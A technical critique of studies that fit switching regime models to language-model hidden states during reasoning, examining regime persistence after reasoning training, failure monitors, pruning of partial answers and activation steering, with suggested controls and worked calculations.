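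The reasoning-trained models seem closer to the second case. For Qwen 1.5B on MATH, switching evenly among regimes would give a gap of about 0.31, but the reported value is 0.08. Traces must therefore move slowly between some groups of regimes. These groups could correspond to early and late parts of a solution, or to two kinds of problem, in which case each trace would stay in one group. Comparing the regimes' shares across problems would distinguish these possibilities, but the transition table alone does not.

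The gap also tends to be smaller when there are more regimes, because λ₂ is the largest of K − 1 eigenvalues. This is less of a concern for Llama 8B, whose gap halves while its average K hardly changes.

### Whether longer traces raise the number of regimes

Reasoning-trained models usually write much more than ordinary models. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), two ordinary models averaged 179 and 298 tokens per solution on GSM8K. The baseline in *Think When You Need* (2025), built on DeepSeek's reasoning-trained Qwen 1.5B, averaged 2,567 tokens on MATH problems. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

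Since BIC tends to select more regimes from more data, longer traces alone could raise K. Suppose d = 10 and both models solve the 7,473 GSM8K problems, with 6 moves per trace for the base model and 40 for the reasoning-trained model. For BIC to select a fifth regime, it must add 0.021 per move to the log-likelihood for the base model and 0.0036 for the reasoning-trained model. An improvement between these two values would add a regime only for the reasoning-trained model, even if the two models had identical dynamics.

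Some results do not fit this explanation. The reasoning-trained Llama 8B has fewer regimes than its base model on GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, and Qwen 14B has three in both versions on MATH. One possible reason is that base models don't always write short traces, since a model not trained to stop may continue past its answer. Harrasse and colleagues give no average trace lengths, so this is hard to check. A direct test would keep only enough of the reasoning-trained model's traces to match the base model's number of moves, and then select K again.

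Matching the length of individual traces is harder. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined three of DeepSeek's reasoning-trained models, including Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B, and associated the opening words "Okay" and "Alright" with longer reasoning, and "First" and "To" with shorter reasoning. Selecting a model's shortest traces would therefore also select for a style. The paper also forced each opening and let the model continue freely, which suggests a control. If forced openings give one model longer and shorter traces for the same questions, fitting the two sets separately would show how much K and persistence vary without any change in training.

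### Problems that both models solve

Base models make more mistakes, and wrong solutions may contain digressions or repetition. Harrasse and colleagues therefore refitted the switching linear dynamical system, with K fixed at 5, to GSM8K problems that both members of a pair had solved (1,065 for Qwen 1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen 14B). They considered the sets from the other benchmarks too small, and they report no such control for Llama 8B or the 32B pair.

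| Pair | Mean segment length, in sentences | Mean persistence in the transition table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.18 → 4.73 | 0.56 → 0.69 |
| Qwen 14B | 2.86 → 8.65 | 0.71 → 0.90 |

Correctness therefore cannot explain the whole difference in these two pairs, at least on problems easy enough for both models. A difference in K cannot explain it either, since both models used all five regimes.

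Fixing K at five, however, gives the base models more regimes than their data supported, which may have lowered their persistence. On GSM8K, BIC had selected an average of 3.4 regimes for the base Qwen 1.5B and 3.6 for the base Qwen 14B. The choice of K can even reverse the result. Over all GSM8K traces, persistence for Qwen 14B falls from 0.81 in the base model to 0.75 in the reasoning-trained model when each has its own K, but rises from 0.74 to 0.82 when both have five regimes.

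Neither convention is clearly right. A better comparison would plot persistence against K for both models and check whether one curve lies above the other throughout. At K = 5, the reasoning-trained model has higher persistence in all 12 combinations with available figures. For Llama 8B the two conventions agree, probably because BIC gives both versions nearly the same number of regimes. I would put more weight on that pair than on the other two.

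Segment length is also a flawed measure because the end of a trace cuts off the last segment. At a persistence of 0.9, dividing the number of sentences by the expected number of segments gives about 5.3 for a trace of 10 sentences and 9.2 for one of 100. Longer traces therefore produce longer segments even when persistence is the same. The figures in the right-hand column still rise, although they do not have this bias.

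### Giving both models the same text

The control does not hold the text constant. A base model may solve a problem in four lines, while its reasoning-trained counterpart restates the question, works through it and checks the answer twice. The hidden states would follow different paths through these texts even if the two networks processed every sentence identically. Shuffling the sentences shrinks or reverses the difference in segment length, but this shows only that sentence order matters, and sentence order is also a property of the text.

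To separate the two, the analyst can feed the same finished traces to both models and record the hidden states as each one reads. The number of sentences, their wording and their order are then identical. The test should use traces from both authors:

| | Text by the base model | Text by the reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | A | B |
| Reasoning-trained model reads | C | D |

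Harrasse and colleagues compare a base model reading its own text with a reasoning-trained model reading its own text, so both the model and the text change. If the two models were given the same text, a difference in their regimes would show that training changed how the network represents that text. If their regimes are similar on both the base model's text and the reasoning-trained model's text, training mainly changed what the model writes, and the regimes indirectly measure style.

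Each model also reads text it would be unlikely to write, which may disturb its hidden states. If the base model had shorter regimes in B than the reasoning-trained model had in D, the unfamiliar text could be the cause. That explanation would be less likely if the base model also had shorter regimes in A, where the text is familiar to it, than the reasoning-trained model had in C.

### Checkpoints during training

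Harrasse and colleagues also trained Llama 8B themselves on 100,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They saved the model at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training, and fitted regimes at layer 31 on GSM8K and MATH.

Most of the change came early, with the number of regimes rising from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH in the first quarter of training. Around the middle of training, distance from uniform peaked at 0.603 on GSM8K and 0.584 on MATH, while the spectral gap fell to its lowest values, 0.065 and 0.078. Both measures then moved partway back.

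Persistence fell over the run, so the extra regimes must have caused the rise in distance from uniform. On MATH, that distance reached 0.584, and it cannot exceed 0.5 in a model with two regimes. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that persistence may need longer training, or training of all the weights, to recover. That is possible, but then the study does not support the claim in the paper's title that reasoning training induces persistent states.

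The jump from 2 regimes to 9 may also be an artifact of trace length. If the model learned to write long traces in the first quarter of training, BIC was computed on much more data from the same 500 problems, which can favor more regimes. Plotting trace length and the number of regimes at each checkpoint would show whether they rose together.

### The explanation by rewards

Harrasse and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may be what makes regimes last longer after reasoning training. In this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and updates make successful attempts more likely. Pretraining rewards only next-token prediction, but they argue that a reward for the whole solution favours coherent strategies and so makes it worthwhile to continue with the current one.

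They formalise this with a controller that chooses among K options at each step. V_k(x) is the expected reward from following option k at state x, and the controller picks k with probability proportional to exp(V_k(x)/β), where β controls how random the choice is. If option i beats every alternative by at least γ in a share 1 − δ of states, its average probability of being the next choice is at least

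(1 − δ) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−γ/β))

With five options, δ = 0.1 and γ/β = 3, this is 0.75.

The inequality is correct, but it cannot guarantee that several regimes are persistent at once. Only one option can be best at each state, so if one leads in 90% of states, the other four share the remaining 10%. For all five to meet the condition, 1 − δ could be at most 0.2, and the guaranteed persistence would then be below 1/5, the level of random switching. The argument needs the margin only at states where option i is already in force, but this assumes that the current option is usually the best one to continue, which is most of what the argument was supposed to explain.

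Rewarding correct answers does not obviously make a model switch regimes less often. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for following a fixed output format. During training, its responses grew longer, it began to verify its work and explore alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. A model that often interrupts itself to check its work could easily switch regimes more often.

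The larger problem is that three of the four reasoning-trained models never received such rewards, because DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) states that the distilled Llama 8B was trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the whole family the same way, including the 1.5B and 14B Qwen models. The checkpoint study that Harrasse and colleagues cite as empirical support for the reward explanation also used imitation.

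Rewards could still have acted indirectly. If reinforcement learning made R1's reasoning steadier, its traces would be steadier too, and a student could learn that steadiness by copying them. But the student is trained on next-token prediction, which under this argument creates no pressure toward persistence. Any indirect effect of rewards must therefore come through the text of the traces, which makes the same-text experiment even more important.

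The explanation could apply directly only to QwQ-32B. According to TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025), the Qwen team trained it from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning with outcome-based rewards. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that its training also included supervised fine-tuning. Its persistence is higher than the base model's on all four benchmarks, by 0.05 on average. For Llama 8B, which learned only by imitation, the average rise is 0.12. One reward-trained pair is too few to rule out the explanation, but rewards are evidently not necessary for persistence to rise.

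A better comparison is possible at 32B, because DeepSeek also released an imitation-trained model of that size built on Qwen2.5. Fitting regimes to the base model, the DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, at the same layer and for several values of K, would compare the two kinds of training within the same model size and family. If persistence were higher in QwQ-32B than in the imitation-trained model on the same text, that would be the first direct evidence for the reward explanation.

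## Using regimes to detect or avoid failures

A regime that matches no reasoning phase could still be useful if it reliably accompanies failure. To describe a failure afterwards, an analyst can use smoothed probabilities. A warning during generation must rely on filtered probabilities, and it helps only if it comes before the error is obvious from the text. Preventing a failure is harder still, because the analyst must show that the outcome would have been worse without the intervention. A regime that begins only after the model's mistake can help an analyst describe the failure well, but not predict or prevent it.

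### Induced misinformation

Carson and Reisizadeh studied failures that they induced themselves, in about 3,000 dialogues of roughly 50 sentences each on twelve themes. They generated the dialogues in pairs, with Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. One dialogue in each pair contained only neutral questions, while the other also contained prompts that pushed the model toward a false claim. They computed the belief score at every step as

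b = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

In some dialogues this score stayed low at first, despite the misleading prompts, and then rose abruptly.

With K = 3, the switching model predicted the next reduced state with an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. It predicted whether the final belief score would exceed 0.5 with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. The paper gives two sets of baseline figures, so it is unclear how much better these results are than the baselines.

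| Baseline result | Main text | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| R², one linear rule | About 0.45 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| R², recurrent network | 0.57–0.58 | 0.48 and 0.46 |
| Final-belief accuracy, all baselines | 0.62–0.78 | 0.52–0.68 |

The switching model's R² is higher than the recurrent network's by 0.11 to 0.15 according to the main text, but by about 0.23 according to the table. For Llama, the switching model's final-belief accuracy is 0.10 or 0.20 higher than the best baseline's.

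Even the smaller lead in R² is surprising. A recurrent network can learn to approximate the forward pass of a switching model, and with about 147,000 transitions it should not fall far behind. The gap could arise because the network was poorly trained, or because the switching model's regime probabilities were computed using later hidden states.

The paper names the three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed) after ranges of the belief score. But the switching model is fitted to hidden states, and expectation-maximization does not force its regimes to match these ranges. Since K-means supplied the starting values, the regimes could instead separate groups of themes. The paper does not include a table of regimes against belief scores, which would show whether the two match. It also states that misleading prompts "dramatically increased" the chance of entering the misinformed regime,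 but does not give the probabilities.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each trajectory the predictor saw. Carson and Reisizadeh trained a small neural network to convert a reduced state into a belief score. If the predictor had all 50 states, this network could compute the final belief from the last one without forecasting. Every method could have done the same, so the linear baseline's accuracy of 0.52 to 0.55 suggests that the predictions started earlier. But a prediction made before the misleading prompts appear can't anticipate them unless the analyst supplies their timing, as the analyst did in the simulations by adding displacements to the state. If the switching model had this information and the baselines did not, the comparison was unfair.

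The presence of misleading prompts may itself strongly predict the final score. Suppose half the dialogues are neutral and all of these end with a low score, while 76% of the dialogues with misleading prompts end with a high score. Predicting a high score whenever a dialogue contains misleading prompts would then be right 88% of the time. The comparison should therefore use only the dialogues with misleading prompts.

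A simpler monitor would ask the model about the claim at step 10 or 20 and assume the answer won't change. The hidden states would have an advantage over this method if they also worked for claims nobody had thought to ask about. The analyst could test this by fitting everything on eleven themes and predicting the twelfth.

The simulations are more convincing as a description of the shifts, though the evidence is still weak. Carson and Reisizadeh compared the simulated and real final belief scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and obtained p > 0.3. With 100 trajectories in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points would still give such a p-value. They withheld the fitted parameters in case others used them to search for manipulation strategies, so anyone checking the result independently would have to fit the model again.

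### An online monitor based on a grading model

Abbas designed his monitor to run while the language model is still working. The monitor observes scores from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. It has three modes (Normal, Insight and Backtrack), each with its own linear rule for the continuous state underlying the scores.

Since there are too many possible sequences of modes to track them all, a particle filter keeps a limited number of sampled ones, called particles. Each particle has a weight and, in the Rao-Blackwellized version that Abbas uses, an exact mean and variance for the continuous state. Sampling is therefore needed only for the modes. A filter of this kind processes each new step as follows:

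1. Draw the next mode of each particle from the transition table.
2. Apply that mode's linear rule to the particle's mean and variance, and predict the next score.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the actual score under this prediction.
4. Move the mean toward the value that the score implies. The correction is larger when the state was uncertain and smaller when the grader is noisy.
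5. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy them and drop the lightest ones.

The total weight of the particles in each mode is then its filtered probability.

In an invented example, the state is on the same scale as the grader's scores and is estimated at 0.7. The Normal regime leaves the state unchanged, Insight raises it by 0.2, and Backtrack lowers it by 0.3. The estimate, each movement and each score have a variance of 0.01. The grader then gives a score of 0.4.

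| Mode | Probability before | Predicted score | Probability after | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 0.7 | 63.7% | 0.50 |
| Insight | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.57 |
| Backtrack | 10% | 0.4 | 35.7% | 0.40 |

The probability of Backtrack rises, but Normal is still more likely because the low score may be a grading error. The overall estimate is 0.46. The calculation uses no later scores, so it avoids the hindsight problem.

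The monitor's particles are different hypotheses about one existing solution, which it only evaluates. In *Rollout Roulette* (2025), each particle is a separate partial answer, and the method searches for a better answer by using the grader's scores to determine which ones the language model continues.

On GSM8K, Abbas reports an AUC of 0.850, which is comparable to strong baselines. This means that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time. The difference is larger in expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate across groups of solutions with similar predictions, weighted by group size. The monitor's error is 0.111, compared with 0.305 for the plain average of the grader's scores and 0.311 for an exponential moving average, which gives recent scores more weight.

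An average of grades for individual steps is not meant to be the probability of a correct final answer. If solutions with an average grade of 0.6 are right 90% of the time, the calibration error is 0.3, but a lookup table built from a few hundred labelled solutions could correct it. The AUC stays the same if the correction preserves the order of the solutions. A fair comparison would recalibrate the baselines on the same labelled data used to fit the monitor. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that particle filtering tends to be overconfident when a process reward model guides it, which is some reason to expect raw grades to need recalibration.

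Good calibration isn't enough for a useful monitor either. Predicting the overall success rate for every solution would give a calibration error near zero and an AUC of 0.5.

The moving-average baseline is close to the monitor without switching, because the exact filter for a single mode that leaves the state unchanged apart from noise soon becomes an exponential moving average of the scores. The similar AUCs therefore suggest that the three modes add little to the ranking of solutions. The monitor's better calibration could come from the modes or from how it turns its state into a probability. Comparing it with a one-mode filter that uses the same final step would distinguish these explanations.

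On average, the monitor reached its verdict with 12% of the steps remaining and lost no accuracy. In a ten-step solution, this saves about one step, which helps only if running the grader takes less computation than generating that step. It is also unclear whether the early alarms come before errors or after them. Some benchmarks mark the first wrong step in each solution, so the analyst could check by counting how many alarms come before it.

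On the harder MATH problems, Abbas reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.607, the highest of the methods tested. Random scores would give an area equal to the share of solutions in the class being detected. The abstract does not give that share, and 0.607 would be a large improvement over random scores if it were 20% but a small one if it were 55%. The monitor was again much better calibrated than the baselines that ranked solutions well.

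None of these results shows that regimes in hidden states can predict failure, because the observations are grades. A direct test would apply the same filter to hidden states and compare the two monitors on the same solutions.

### Pruning partial answers

Harrasse and colleagues use regimes fitted to hidden states to choose between partial answers. They first estimate a value V(s) for each regime from the correctness of past answers, with negative values for regimes associated with failure. The detour score of a trace is the share of its steps in these regimes:

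D = (number of steps with V(s_t) < 0) / T

A partial answer with ten sentences, three of them in failure-linked regimes, has a detour score of 0.3.

Their method, PrefixGuard, generates four partial answers, each up to 25% of the token budget. It ranks them by a fixed combination of a measure of reasoning quality from the CEBRA encoder, the value of the regime transitions, their probability, and a penalty for the detour score. It completes only the top-ranked one, generates some additional answers from scratch, and picks the final answer with another fixed score.

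The comparison method is self-consistency, which generates several complete answers and takes a majority vote.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9 → 68.8 | 18.8 → 25.5 | 22.4 → 26.0 | 54.2 → 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 87.5 → 91.7 | 5.5 → 10.2 | 30.2 → 28.1 | 87.5 → 100.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.3 → 20.8 | 13.5 → 16.7 | 8.9 → 9.9 | 68.8 → 76.6 |

The arrows run from self-consistency's accuracy to PrefixGuard's, in percent. PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of the 12 settings. Its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

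The test sets were small. The means and standard deviations fit four runs per setting on at most 48 problems, though these sizes don't always match the ones listed in the paper. For example, Qwen 14B scored 91.7% on GSM8K in every run, which is possible with 12 problems (11 correct) but not with the 18 listed. The largest gain, 12.5 points for Qwen 14B on SVAMP, is the least reliable. Self-consistency averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 21.7, which over four runs can only mean three scores of 100% and one of 50%, so the whole gain comes from one bad self-consistency run. Without this setting, and with the others weighted by their apparent size, the average gain is about 3.4 points.

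If there were four independent runs, the gain is more than twice its standard error only for Llama 8B on GSM8K. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence. If the twelve settings were independent and there were no real effect, the probability of gains in at least 11 would be 0.3%. The true probability is higher because the settings share models, but the full procedure probably beats self-consistency on these problems.

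The choice of problems may explain part of the advantage. Harrasse and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. Majority voting does badly on hard questions where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of the samples are right and 50% share the same wrong answer, a vote over many samples nearly always fails, while a single random sample succeeds 30% of the time. Picking a sample at random, which uses no information about the regimes, could therefore beat self-consistency. The paper should have reported the accuracy of a single random answer.

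The two methods may also have used different amounts of computation. Generating four quarter-length partial answers and then completing one of them takes as much computation as 1.75 full-length answers, not counting the additional answers. The paper does not report how many additional answers were generated or how many samples were used in the majority vote. It also omits the token budget, which matters because a short solution could be complete before the 25% cut-off, and PrefixGuard would then be comparing finished answers.

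No ablation separates the switching model's contribution from the rest of the score. The simplest control would choose one of the four partial answers at random and leave everything else unchanged. Another would replace the regimes with K-means clusters of the same encoded states, each with its own success rate. This would keep the information about position but remove the linear rules and the Markov chain. If the clusters worked equally well, pruning would not need the switching model.

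Estimating regime values across different problems can also be misleading, because a regime may be common on hard problems without causing failure. Suppose that frequent checking raises accuracy from 35% to 45% on hard problems and from 88% to 92% on easy ones, but hard problems make up 80% of the traces with frequent checking and only 20% of the others. Traces with frequent checking are then right 54% of the time, and the others 77%. The checking regime would get a negative value, and PrefixGuard would tend to reject partial answers that contain useful checks. Comparing several traces of the same problem when estimating V(s) would avoid this. The traces should come from problems outside the test set, but the paper does not specify whether they did.

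In the same experiment, Llama 8B generated at least one correct answer for 70.3% of the MMLU-Pro problems, which is the upper limit for any selection method. PrefixGuard chose a correct answer for only 26.0%. Harrasse and colleagues call the final selection the main bottleneck.

### Steering with transplanted dynamics

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to improve a base model by shifting its hidden states using the rules fitted to its reasoning-trained counterpart. Every 20 tokens, they encode the base model's current state, assign it to the nearest regime of the reasoning-trained model, and find the most probable next regime in that model's transition table. They multiply the odds of this target regime by e⁸, or about 3,000, and predict the next encoded state twice, once with the original probabilities and once with the altered ones. A linear decoder converts the difference between the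 two predictions into a direction in the base model's hidden-state space, and they shift the hidden state in that direction.

In most cases, the method pushes the base model to follow the rule of its current regime more closely. This is because these regimes persist, so the most probable next regime is usually the current one. If the probability of staying in a regime is 80%, the method raises it to 99.99%. The paper describes this as steering toward transitions characteristic of the reasoning-trained model.

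The size of the push does not depend on how different the two predictions are. The formula rescales the direction to a length of 8 whenever the hidden state is longer than 10 units, so even a tiny and possibly meaningless difference produces a full-sized push.

The interventions were at layer 27 of Qwen 1.5B and layer 31 of Llama 8B, which the paper elsewhere calls the final layers. If the push is added to the output of the last layer, no later layer can process it, and attention at later tokens can't use it. It can then change only the probabilities for the next token, so the method would amount to occasionally biasing the choice of a word.

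The test used the same kind of hard problem, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Harrasse and colleagues generated eight steered attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

| Model and dataset | Problems | Share solved with steering | Success rate per attempt that would give this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 50 | 0.60 | 10.8% |
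| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 49 | 0.24 | 3.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, SVAMP | 27 | 0.22 | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 30 | 0.46 | 7.4% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 50 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| Llama 8B, MMLU-Pro | 49 | 0.28 | 4.0% |

The last column gives a calculation of how low a success rate per attempt would produce these results, assuming the rate is the same for every problem in a set.

The unsteered score is zero because of how the problems were selected, so it is not a proper control. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, and has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts without steering. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, the unsteered model would solve 47% of the selected problems on a second set of eight attempts. The results in the table could therefore arise even if steering had no effect.

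Harrasse and colleagues do not report results from another eight unsteered attempts at the same problems with the same sampling settings, a control that would be simple to run. They also do not report results from pushes of equal length in random directions. This second control matters because any disturbance can make the eight attempts more varied, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, eight random guesses would include the right answer 57% of the time, about twice the share that the steered Llama solved.

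A further test would be to steer the model toward a randomly chosen regime. If this worked as well as steering toward the most probable one, the transition table would not be responsible for the improvement. It would also be useful to test steering on problems the model normally solves, since an intervention that helps it solve some hard problems may make it fail on easier ones.

### What a failure monitor has to beat

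The most direct competitor is a linear probe, a classifier trained on the same hidden states to predict whether the answer will be correct. It needs labelled answers, but so do the regime values in PrefixGuard. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* evaluates a probe at every token and tracks how its predicted probability changes. Features such as the probability's trend, its volatility and the level where it settles separated future behaviours better than a single reading did. A switching model therefore has to beat a probe that also uses changes over time, because otherwise its advantage could come from having more than one reading.

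Text length may also predict failure, because language models often write more on difficult problems. A live monitor can use only the number of tokens so far, and its regime features must also come from the text so far. The number of steps in a "failure" regime over a whole trace partly measures length, and a comparison that includes finished traces gives the monitor information it wouldn't have in use.

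The probabilities of the sampled tokens are another baseline that takes little extra computation, because the language model already calculates them. Their average logarithm over the last few sentences falls when the model is repeatedly uncertain about the next token. If the regimes mainly separate confident from uncertain text, this average should predict failure about as well as the regimes do.

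A monitor can have a high AUC by separating easy questions from hard ones, with no information about the reasoning. If half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%, a monitor that separates only the two types has an AUC of 0.81, but it can't separate successful from failed attempts at the same question. One baseline should therefore use only the hidden state at the end of the question, before any reasoning. The analyst should also calculate AUC for each question, using several attempts, and average the results.

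AUC doesn't show how many alarms would be false in practice. If 5% of traces fail, and the monitor catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the successful ones, only about 30% of its alarms are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the system generates one more answer, but much more if it abandons a correct solution.

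To measure what the regimes add, the analyst can train one classifier on the probe's readings, the length so far, the token probabilities and the question baseline, and a second on the same inputs plus the filtered regime probabilities. Testing both on unseen questions after 25%, 50% and 75% of a fixed token budget would show whether the regimes improve the prediction, and how early. The comparison should leave out traces that already contain the model's answer, since reading that answer is easier than predicting it.
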